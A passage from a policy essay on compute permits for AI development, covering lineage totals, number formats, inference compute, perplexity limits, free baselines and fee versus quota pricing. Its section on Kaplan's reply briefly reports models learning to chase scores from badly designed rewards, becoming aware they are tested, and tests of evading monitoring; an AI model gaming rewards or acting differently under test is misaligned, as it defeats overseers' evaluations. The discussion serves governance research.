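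This would make it very hard to hide a large model's contribution to a smaller one, but the totals would soon stop meaning much. If a university trained a model with 10^23 FLOP on text that included the output of a 10^26 model, the law would treat the university's model as slightly larger than the 10^26 one. Any large collection of recent web pages probably contains some AI-written text, so most new models would inherit enormous totals. The exemption for older data would help only developers who could train without any text written since 2021.

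Part of the difficulty comes from using one total for both the ceiling and the charge. The ceiling should apply to all the compute that contributed to a model, while the charge should apply only to new compute the holder has used. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then makes ten specialised versions, each with another 10^24. Each version has a lineage total of 3.1 × 10^25, which the regulator should compare with the ceiling. But the developer has used only 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Charging for the sum of the ten lineage totals, 3.1 × 10^26, would count the base model ten times.

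The regulator should keep a lineage total for each model and a separate total of new operations for each holder. The same approach should apply to merged models, which some developers make by training several branches in parallel and combining them. Erben and colleagues note that the branches' compute adds up but capabilities do not rise in proportion. It is still safer to count every branch toward the ceiling, with each shared stage included once. The developer has already paid for these operations and should not be charged for them again at the merger.

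### Number formats

A computer can use more or fewer bits to represent a number. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but faster to multiply. An H100 chip, for example, performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If the law counts all operations equally, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers uses up its permits about twice as fast on the same chips.

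The compute-graph proposal converts multiplications in each number format into "standard FLOP". Its weights are very different from those that would follow from TPP, the speed measure in US export rules.

| Number format | Standard FLOP per multiplication | Weight if proportional to length, as in TPP (8-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (NF4) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 1.0 | 1 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 1.2 | 2 |
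| 32-bit (FP32) | 1.3 | 4 |
| 64-bit (FP64) | 1.33 | 8 |

The switch to 8-bit numbers would leave the count unchanged under TPP weights, since the chip does twice as many operations and each counts half as much. The count would rise by about two-thirds under the proposal's weights. TPP is useful for comparing chips, because a chip gets about the same score whichever format its owner intends to use. But a regulator measuring work done would rather know how much each operation contributes to training, and halving the length of the numbers does not normally halve that contribution.

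The weights in the proposal are negotiable examples. It suggests basing the final ones on evidence, such as comparisons of how well models predict text when their training runs differ only in number format. Until that evidence exists for current methods, a legislature could count all operations equally and state which format it had in mind when it chose the limits. It should count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, as California's law does.

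### Linked sites and related companies

All the operations that contribute to one model belong to one run, wherever and whenever they take place. If a developer trains a model for 90 days at three sites with 8,000 H100s each, every site performs about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the run totals 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that pauses a run in March and resumes it in June has still carried out one run.

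A limit on a cluster's speed needs a test for which sites form a single cluster. A permit law could start from the test in the November 2026 export rule, which checks for shared resources and balanced workloads. It could also count sites as one cluster if their network connections would let them train a model jointly, even if they haven't done so yet.

For yearly totals, the permit holder should be the ultimate parent company and everything it controls, with one free baseline for the whole group. If two groups train a model together, the full run counts toward the ceiling, and they can divide the charge in proportion to the compute each contributed.

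Operations run on rented chips should count toward the customer's total, because the customer decides what to compute. The cloud company should report the chips it owns and who rents them, but it should not pay for the same operations again. Three unrelated customers of one data centre would then each have their own free baseline, unless they were working on the same model.

### Compute used after training

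Rules that count only training compute have a large gap, because a developer can make a finished model perform better by letting it compute for longer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a single answer can require many times more operations without adding to the model's training total.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 200 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer and 2 × 10^16 for 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so inference will have used more compute than training once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. If this model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, that point comes at about 30 trillion, which a popular service could plausibly reach.

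Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The faster rise is not due only to longer computation, because developers also gave reasoning models more reinforcement learning. A good count of training operations would include the reinforcement learning but not the extra operations used to produce each answer.

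A permit law could close part of the gap by counting inference according to its purpose. If a developer runs a model to produce training data or practice attempts for its next model, those operations should count toward the next model's training total. If it runs thousands of AI agents to do its research, those operations should count toward any yearly limit meant to slow progress. Inference that answers customers matters mainly for revenue. Safety testers also need to know how much compute a user could afford to buy for a task, because a model that fails a dangerous task with little compute might succeed with much more.

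### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. Developers could therefore track progress by how well their models predict text outside their training data.

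Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. If the model assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −log p. The average loss over many tokens is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss when researchers measure it after pretraining. A lower value means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

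The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on text from OpenAI's internal codebase. A newer model began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until developers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Mint's *Explained* reports that he considers this urgent because AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

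Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity doesn't have to be revised when researchers find a better way to train. The same compute then produces a lower perplexity, which the limit already accounts for.

Pachocki also lists four weaknesses: developers test on different data, a score does not correspond to any particular task, reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. The problem of different test data looks fixable. Microsoft has already scored one of its models on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

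They worry more about companies manipulating the score, and would want technical auditors to read the training code and data. Researchers would also keep finding better methods while the limit held. Someone could leak or steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit rose. They still favour the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party acts as judge, because it would give people more time and other limits could follow. But they think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers.

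### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December 2026. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

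| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

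The table also gives Pachocki some support. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both ordinary models without long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's own summary, that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. That is a serious defect in a measure used for a ceiling, which is supposed to be an upper bound.

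Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in that training may teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. This is weak evidence that bigger base models are safer, because, as Kaplan points out, models have also become more aware that they are being tested.

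Kaplan also repeated McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is at least as much of a problem for a permit scheme. IT之家 reports that many took far less, and outsiders had generally assumed much more. A charge starting at 10^26 FLOP would not have applied to most of these models. Measuring perplexity would at least have captured the better pre-training.

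Kaplan suggests replacing a single limit on loss with capability scores taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors based at the companies could check the results. He would also have developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

None of these measures could replace compute throughout a tiered permit. A regulator can sell a company another 10^25 operations and add them to its total, but it can't sell 0.02 of loss or add one model's test score to another's. A cloud company also can't work out a customer's loss from the customer's chip use. Compute therefore remains the most practical unit for the baseline and the paid increments. The case for using compute alone is much weaker for the ceiling, because a developer with good methods can build a very capable model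 well below the limit. For the ceiling, the regulator should also be able to stop a run or a release because of test results, even if the operations are within the permit.

### Units for each aim

| Aim | Main unit | What the regulator should add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a catastrophe | FLOP per model, including its lineage | Capability tests at realistic inference budgets, and cluster FLOP/s as an early warning |
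| Slow AI progress | FLOP per holder per year spent on AI research, including experiments and research agents | A definition of research use, and possibly a limit on pretraining loss |
| Raise revenue | FLOP per holder per year, including inference | A rule that only one company pays for each operation |
| Widen access | H100-equivalents supplied to a user for a set time | A record of who actually used them |
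| Save energy | Kilowatt-hours | Separate figures for training and inference |

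## Setting the free baseline

With compute as the unit, the law still has to say who or what receives a free baseline and how large it is. The choice of recipient can matter more than the size. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If all of that went on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would buy very roughly 3 × 10^28 FLOP a year. A baseline of 10^26 FLOP would exempt most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 if it applied to each training run, but only about a third of one percent of Anthropic's compute if it applied to each company's annual total.

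### Runs, people, countries and companies

If the free baseline applied to each run, a developer would get a new one with every run, so the charge has to apply to a permit holder whose total compute use the regulator can add up over a year.

A baseline for each person would treat everyone alike. Suppose every adult could use 10^22 FLOP a year, which is the free level in one draft treaty and about what three H100s can perform in 90 days. A thousand people could then pool their allowances and train a model with 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would have to forbid pooling and find a way to enforce the ban. Personal allowances could still work for hobbyists and independent researchers.

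If each country gets a baseline, its government has to divide it up, and somebody has to decide how much each country should get. The 2025 US export rule gave India and Malta the same quota of about 50,000 H100s, or one chip for every 29,000 people in India and every 11 in Malta. Quotas based on population would be fairer, but countries with few developers could then attract foreign ones by offering them unused allowance.

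Companies are the most practical holders of the free allowance because they buy the chips, sign the cloud contracts and pay the bills. But giving each company its own allowance rewards a developer for splitting into several companies. If the first 10^25 FLOP each year are free and the rest are charged at an illustrative $100,000 per 10^24 FLOP, about 7% of the cost of renting the chips, a developer that uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year owes $3 million. It would owe nothing if it split the work equally among itself and three new subsidiaries.

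Companies could split up to claim more than one free baseline, as some American businesses did with corporate income tax in the 1950s and 1960s. The first $25,000 of each corporation's profit was exempt from the higher rate, so these businesses divided themselves into dozens of corporations. In 1969 Congress began phasing out the extra exemptions, and eventually companies under common control had to share one.

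### Common-ownership rules

California's SB 53 already has a rule of this kind for revenue. It counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large, and it treats two companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. In the EU, the AI Office oversees certain AI systems if the company that built them belongs to the same group as the developer of the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A permit law could apply SB 53's test to compute, and it should cover companies that one person or family owns directly, since these have no parent company to trace.

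Minority stakes are harder to count. The EU's definition of a small business counts all of a linked company's staff and turnover if one company holds a majority of the other's votes, and a proportional share if the stake is between 25% and 50%. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, so the same method would add about 27% of OpenAI's compute to Microsoft's total. OpenAI would be paying for permits for that compute too. A simpler rule would ignore minority stakes unless the investor can decide what the company trains. The choice would make little financial difference to companies of this size, because one free baseline saves its holder at most $1 million a year at the illustrative price.

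A start-up that takes over a team, chips or an unfinished model from an older group could be required to share that group's baseline for its first twelve months. Public bodies need an exception that gives them separate allowances, because a strict ownership test might treat every state university in a country as one holder with one allowance.

### How large the free amount should be

The regulator should first find out how many developers a proposed baseline would exempt. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 public models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from 12 developers, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level. Two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, though Epoch called one of those estimates speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found far more models above 10^23 FLOP.

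| Baseline per run | H100s needed for 90 days | Public models at or above it, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 32 | at least 324 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 | at least 33 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 | about 2 |

It may be harmless to exempt one small developer but harmful to exempt all of them. A company can use its full free baseline of 10^25 FLOP a year with about 800 H100s. A thousand such companies, with 800,000 H100s between them, could perform 10^28 FLOP a year within their free baselines. They would have to work together to train one very large model with that compute, and the aggregation rule would then count it as a single run. But a scheme meant to slow research would not limit their separate experiments.

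OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that the total is probably still below half when the laboratories within Google and Meta are included. Much of the remainder presumably belongs to big companies that would also exceed the baseline, so the baseline would exempt a smaller share of compute than these figures suggest.

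The regulator must also compare what it costs to supervise one more developer with what it gains. Suppose checking a developer's records costs $500,000 a year. A developer that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP owes $200,000 at the illustrative price, so the regulator loses $300,000 by supervising it. The regulator breaks even when a developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Supervision at a loss may still be worthwhile for safety, but then the law should give safety as the reason.

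On 29 August 2026, in its first month with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent formal requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies, Mondaq reports. Checking that many companies' chip logs would take a much larger staff than sending the requests.

### The model-count forecast

A baseline that captures a dozen developers today may capture many more within a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed various sizes.

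They began with the total compute available for AI. One source suggested it was growing 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the slower figure three times the weight, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

The simulation divided training compute among models according to the pattern in 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest received about 90% of the training compute, and models in the next tenfold band about 9%. The simulation assumed the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of the year's total. It then drew models at random until it had used up the compute in each band, and this process ran 1,000 times.

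| Size of model | Median count, end of 2026 | Median count, end of 2028 | 90% range, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

Every true count for 2020 to 2023 also fell within the method's 90% range, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy because the model had been fitted to data that included those years. The data leave out many less prominent models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high if the other assumptions hold. Epoch AI's separate forecast was similar, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

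Later evidence suggests that both forecasts are too high for models above 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found ways to improve models with less compute. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 that most of its models that year took less than 10^26 FLOP also suggests that the forecasts are too high. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of its models.

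The forecast for models above 10^25 is harder to correct. If developers divide the same training compute among smaller runs, they produce more models, and many of these will still exceed 10^25. It is also not clear that compute has fallen short, since You finds that Anthropic's spending on it has grown about fourfold a year. But developers may be using more of their compute for experiments and inference than Kumar and Manning assumed. Their range of 103 to 306 models is still usable for planning, though they should probably be less confident in it now.

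The forecast also counts models rather than the developers a permit office deals with. At the ratio in Epoch's 2025 list, 165 models would come from about 60 developers.

To keep the workload steady, Kumar and Manning suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is then 14 to 16 new models above the threshold each year through 2028. But if someone trains a model ten times larger than any before it, everyone else's free amount also rises tenfold, even though smaller models are no safer than before.

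Another approach is to add a money test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's proposed federal rules would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train. These tests are reasonable for deciding who pays but less suitable for safety, since a start-up with no revenue could spend $300 million on one dangerous run and escape Anthropic's test.

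### Keeping the allowance or losing it

The law can let every holder keep its free amount or withdraw the exemption from anyone who crosses the line. With a baseline of 10^25 FLOP and the same illustrative price, the bills are:

| Compute used in a year | Everyone keeps the allowance | Exemption lost on crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | $0 | $0 |
| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $100,000 | $1.1 million |
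| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $1 million | $2 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $9 million | $10 million |

A developer might plan to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. If it loses the whole exemption by exceeding the baseline, cutting its use by about 5% saves $1.05 million in charges, plus about $700,000 in chip rental. If everyone keeps the free allowance, the same cut saves only $50,000 in charges, so the developer would probably use the compute it needs.

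Ending the exemption for holders who cross the line raises only $1 million more from each payer, or $12 million from twelve of them. A government that wants this money can withdraw the allowance gradually, as Britain does with its tax-free allowance for people who earn more than £100,000. If a holder lost one free operation for every two above 10^25 FLOP, its allowance would run out at 3 × 10^25. The effective price would be 50% higher between those two points, but the total charge would not jump.

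Safety duties can create a sudden jump in a developer's burden even if the permit charge doesn't. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will, as the European Commission's *Article 52* page explains. Other duties then apply to the whole model, however slightly it exceeds the threshold. A permit law should start its charges and its most expensive duties at different compute levels, or developers will have two reasons to stop at the same point.

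### Universities, start-ups and poorer countries

Supporters often point out that compute thresholds spare small companies, universities and individual researchers, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this as an advantage. This is a good reason to have a baseline, but the baseline doesn't have to be very high. According to Epoch AI, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Few universities could pay for a run ten times larger, so a baseline of 10^24 would exempt nearly all academic training.

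Start-ups can quickly outgrow a free allowance of 10^25 FLOP. Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, released a model in early 2024 that Epoch estimates took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If every developer keeps the allowance, the charge on that run would be $100,000. A company that can raise the roughly $15 million needed to rent the chips will be able to pay that too.

A free baseline does little for a country without chips, just as a free water allowance does little for a household without a tap, but it can remove paperwork. For example, the 2025 US rule's exemption for about 1,700 H100s would have let one buyer perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year without a licence.

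### Danger below the line

The strongest objection to a generous baseline is that dangerous models will need so little compute that they fit beneath it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was rising about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. Falling hardware prices also make training cheaper. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training to a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years.

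McCandlish thinks the danger is serious enough to justify a lower threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026, and that a 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside the rules. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

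backslashN worries that compute too small for inspectors to monitor may already be dangerous, or soon will be. Nesov replied that this depends on how much the most dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods need a third as much. Repeating it would then take 10^26, ten times a baseline of 10^25. Even if he is right, that margin would last only about another 15 months at Ho and colleagues' rate.

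The regulator has reason to raise the baseline as chips improve, because more harmless developers will cross a fixed line, but also to lower it as algorithms improve, because dangerous models can then be trained with less compute. Since one threshold can't do both, the regulator could raise the baseline for charges with the size of ordinary commercial runs, and require safety tests and incident reports for any sufficiently capable model, including models trained within the free baseline.

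### Signs of failure in the data

If developers are keeping runs below the baseline to avoid a charge, declared runs will cluster just under it, with a gap above. A regulator might find twelve runs between 0.9 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and only one between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25. It could then move the baseline to 8 × 10^24 FLOP and see whether the cluster moves too. If the cloud companies' records show more chip time than the declarations imply, the developers are under-reporting their runs rather than shortening them.

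Public estimates of training compute are too rough to set the baseline. When Epoch has to infer compute from test scores, its estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would scatter any cluster of models near the line across both sides of it. Epoch lists five models between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For one of them, Inflection-2.5, the developer's comparison with GPT-4 implied 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch rounded the figure up because the model outperformed a predecessor trained with 10^25.

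If companies are splitting to get more free compute, a growing number of holders will each use nearly all of their allowance and share directors, staff or cloud accounts. If the baseline is too low, many bills will be smaller than the cost of checking them. If it does nothing for access, most universities' allowances will go unused. To find out whether models in the free tier are becoming dangerous, the regulator has to test some of them and compare their scores with those of paying developers' models from a year or two earlier. Compute declarations alone would not reveal this, because the free-tier models would all be comfortably within the limit.

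## Pricing compute above the baseline

Once a holder has used up its free baseline, the law has to say what the next operation costs. Let U be the new compute that a holder uses over twelve months, and B its free baseline. The charge is

0 if U ≤ B, and otherwise r1 × U1 + r2 × U2 + …,

where U1 is the compute that falls in the first paid tier, r1 is the rate for that tier, and so on upwards. The formula applies only while every model the holder trains stays at or below the ceiling, C, counting the model's whole lineage. Above C there is no rate to apply.

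Suppose the baseline stays at 10^25 FLOP and the illustrative rate of $100,000 per 10^24 FLOP doubles for use above 10^26 FLOP. A developer that uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year pays nothing for the first 10^25, $9 million for the next 9 × 10^25 and $40 million for the last 2 × 10^26, for a total of $49 million.

### Flat, rising and risk-weighted rates

With a flat rate, every paying developer faces the same price for its next operation. Developers buy more compute only when it is worth more to them than it costs, so any reduction comes at the lowest total cost. Rising rates lose some of this advantage. In the example, a large developer would give up work worth $150,000 per 10^24 FLOP after chip costs, while a smaller one in the cheaper tier would go ahead with work worth $110,000. Rising rates give companies another reason to split, since each new permit holder would start again in the cheapest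 tier.

Environmental regulators often use stepped charges anyway, because they want large polluters to feel a high price without imposing it on everyone. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, found a further advantage. A regulator that doesn't know what it costs firms to cut pollution can't choose the right single price, but a rising schedule partly corrects the mistake: if cutting turns out to be expensive, firms pollute more and the price goes up. They calculate how steeply the price should rise with a firm's own pollution:

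slope = δ × (ω² + Nρ²) / (ω² + ρ² + σ²).

Here δ is how fast the harm from one more unit rises with total pollution, and N is the number of firms. Differences between firms have variance σ² if the regulator can see them and ω² if it can't, and uncertainty about the industry as a whole has variance ρ². With N = 12, σ² = 100, ω² = 4 and ρ² = 1, the price should rise only about 15% as fast as the harm from one more unit. AI developers differ enormously and visibly in size, which favours a flat or gently rising rate.

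A regulator might still want rising rates because it thinks large runs are more dangerous than small ones. Annual tiers don't account for this difference, because they ignore the size of each run. A better option would be a surcharge on new operations for any model whose lineage total already exceeds, say, 10^26 FLOP.

The risk weights that Christoph proposed for permits in February 2026 could multiply a charge in the same way. A developer that owes $9 million at a weight of 1 would owe $7.2 million at 0.8 and $13.5 million at 1.5. If better safeguards lowered its weight from 1.5 to 0.8, it would save money as long as they cost less than $6.3 million. Christoph hopes that companies, which now often treat safety as a matter of public relations, would then treat it as a cost they can reduce by investing in it. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme.

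Christoph compares the weights to bank capital rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and concedes that companies could game both. Banks' own risk models tended to produce low weights, and in 2017 international regulators agreed to limit how much capital banks could save by using them. AI evaluators would also have to set a weight before the model exists. The regulator could collect the charge at the highest weight and refund the difference once independent testers have examined the finished model. *Risk Tokens*, a proposal on LessWrong, applies a similar idea to inference, with higher prices for riskier uses of a model.

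### Fees or limits

Instead of charging a fee, a government could limit how much compute developers may use above the baseline. If it knew exactly what developers would lose by using less, it could get the same result with either method. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which method does better when the government has to estimate that loss.

Suppose a regulator wants developers to cut their combined compute use by ten units of 10^26 FLOP a year. It expects the tenth unit to cost them $10 million in lost profit, and each further unit to cost $1 million more than the one before. These estimates are equally likely to be $2 million too high or $2 million too low. The regulator can either charge $10 million per unit ($100,000 per 10^24 FLOP) or order a cut of exactly ten units.

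Under the fee, developers cut compute until cutting another unit would cost them more than $10 million. They cut eight units if cutting is more expensive than expected and twelve if it is cheaper. Under the limit, they cut ten in both cases.

If every unit of compute does $10 million of harm, eight and twelve are the right numbers of units to cut, and the limit makes developers cut too much or too little. But the harm prevented may fall steeply with each additional unit cut. Suppose that cutting the eighth unit prevents $18 million of harm, the ninth $14 million and the tenth $10 million. Developers who stop at eight then save little money compared with the harm they leave in place. The table shows the average losses relative to what a perfectly informed regulator could have achieved.

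| How harm behaves | Average loss with the fee | Average loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit does the same harm | $0 | $2 million |
| Harm changes steeply from unit to unit | $6.4 million | $0.4 million |

Weitzman's general formula is

advantage of the fee = v × (c − b) / 2c²,

where v is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, c is how fast the cost of cutting rises with each unit, and b is how fast the benefit falls. In the example v is 4 and c is 1. With b at 0 the fee is better by $2 million, and with b at 4 the limit is better by $6 million. The formula is an approximation that works best when the errors are small.

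Uncertainty about how harmful AI is does not appear in the formula, because it makes the fee and the limit worse by the same amount. It does matter if costs and harm rise and fall together. A new training method might make each operation more profitable, and so more costly to cut, while also making it more dangerous. Suppose that in the first row of the table, harm per unit rises to $12 million whenever cutting a unit costs $2 million more than expected, and falls to $8 million when it costs $2 million less. The right cut is then always ten units, and the limit beats the fee by $2 million. I think this link between profit and danger is likely in AI, and it is a good reason not to rely on a fee alone.

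A fee has an advantage when there are many independent producers, because those that can cut back at the lowest cost cut back the most. Frontier developers are few and use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together, which makes this advantage smaller.

### Which method suits which aim

A fee suits harm that grows with each unit used, such as carbon emissions from data centres, although in that case the fee should be on the electricity or the carbon itself. A fee also suits raising revenue, since a limit brings in money only if the government sells the permits.

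A limit suits cases where harm jumps at some scale. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft flights. The government could offer a price per flight, but if it set the price too low, too few planes would come. Similarly, if models above some size could help kill millions of people, a regulator needs to know that nobody will train one that large.

Nobody knows where such a jump would occur, which complicates the argument. If it is equally likely anywhere in a wide range, the expected harm rises smoothly with the size of the run, and in theory a fee could match it. Suppose that going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million per life. To match that, the fee on the extra compute would have to be about eleven times the illustrative flat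 rate. If the chance were one in 100, the fee would be $100 billion, which would effectively be a ban. A ceiling is simpler, and it does not require the regulator to estimate such odds to within a factor of ten, which it cannot do.

If the goal is to slow AI progress, there is a case for both a fee and a limit on total compute. Each experiment adds a little to progress, which suggests a fee. But governments that want a slowdown usually care about reaching a particular pace, and with a fee, the pace would depend on how profitable AI turned out to be. A limit would be more reliable, though better algorithms would still weaken its effect.

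### Permits with a fee and a subsidy

A regulator can combine methods. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combines tradable permits with a penalty for exceeding them and a subsidy for leaving them unused. Suppose a developer holds permits for 50 units of 10^24 FLOP above its baseline, and the regulator sets the penalty at $300,000 per unit and the subsidy at $50,000 per unit. If the developer uses 60 units, it pays a penalty of $3 million. If it uses 40, it receives $500,000.

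The market price of a permit stays between the $50,000 subsidy and the $300,000 penalty, because nobody would sell for less than the subsidy or pay another company more than the penalty. If the regulator has issued too few permits, developers can exceed their allowance by paying the penalty. If cutting compute turns out to be cheap, the subsidy gives them a reason to cut further than the permits require.

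Trading also solves the problem with rising rates, because all developers end up facing the same permit price. Kennedy and colleagues point out that the regulator needs a lot of information to choose the best combination of penalty, subsidy and number of permits. It has to know how the costs of cutting back are spread across the actual firms, which is what it was unsure about. Rough values could still work better than a fee or a limit alone.

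In a tiered permit, this mixture of permits, penalty and subsidy belongs between the baseline and the ceiling. A rich developer could train a model of any size by paying a penalty of $300,000 per unit, so the hard ceiling has to remain outside the scheme. The subsidy should apply only to permits that developers bought, or the government would be paying companies for compute they never planned to use.

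### What rate would change behaviour

At 40% of full speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million at $2 an hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. A fee of $1 million adds about 7% to that cost. Rental prices vary with the contract and the type of chip, and the same fee would add 14% at $1 an hour and less than 4% at $4.

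A 7% fee is small compared with how quickly AI is getting cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers would offset the fee in about two weeks. To cancel a full year's gain, the regulator would have to charge five times the chip rental, or about $70 million per 10^25 FLOP, and about $490 million the following year.

The fee is also small compared with what a successful model earns. Suppose a developer expects $2 billion in revenue from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and keeps $1 billion after the cost of serving customers. Training takes $140 million of chip rental, and the fee at the flat rate is $9 million. The developer would still break even if the fee were $860 million, about 95 times as high. A weaker competitor that expects to keep $150 million would have $10 million left after paying for the chips, and the $9 million fee would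 take nearly all of it. A modest fee therefore discourages developers from training models that were barely worth training, but doesn't stop the most capable ones.

In the short run, a fee may change even less. If developers are already buying every advanced chip that factories can make, some will respond to the fee by offering less for chips. Chipmakers would then bear part of the cost, and total compute would hardly fall.

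The flat rate would still raise useful sums if it applied to all AI computing. Anthropic alone would owe roughly $3 billion a year, enough to pay many inspectors, based on the earlier estimate that its spending could rent about 3 × 10^28 FLOP a year.

### A tax on training data

An earlier proposal, written for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), would tax the data that developers use in training. For a given state of a model, it defines

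fee = parameters × bytes of training data × γ − exemption, or zero if that is negative.

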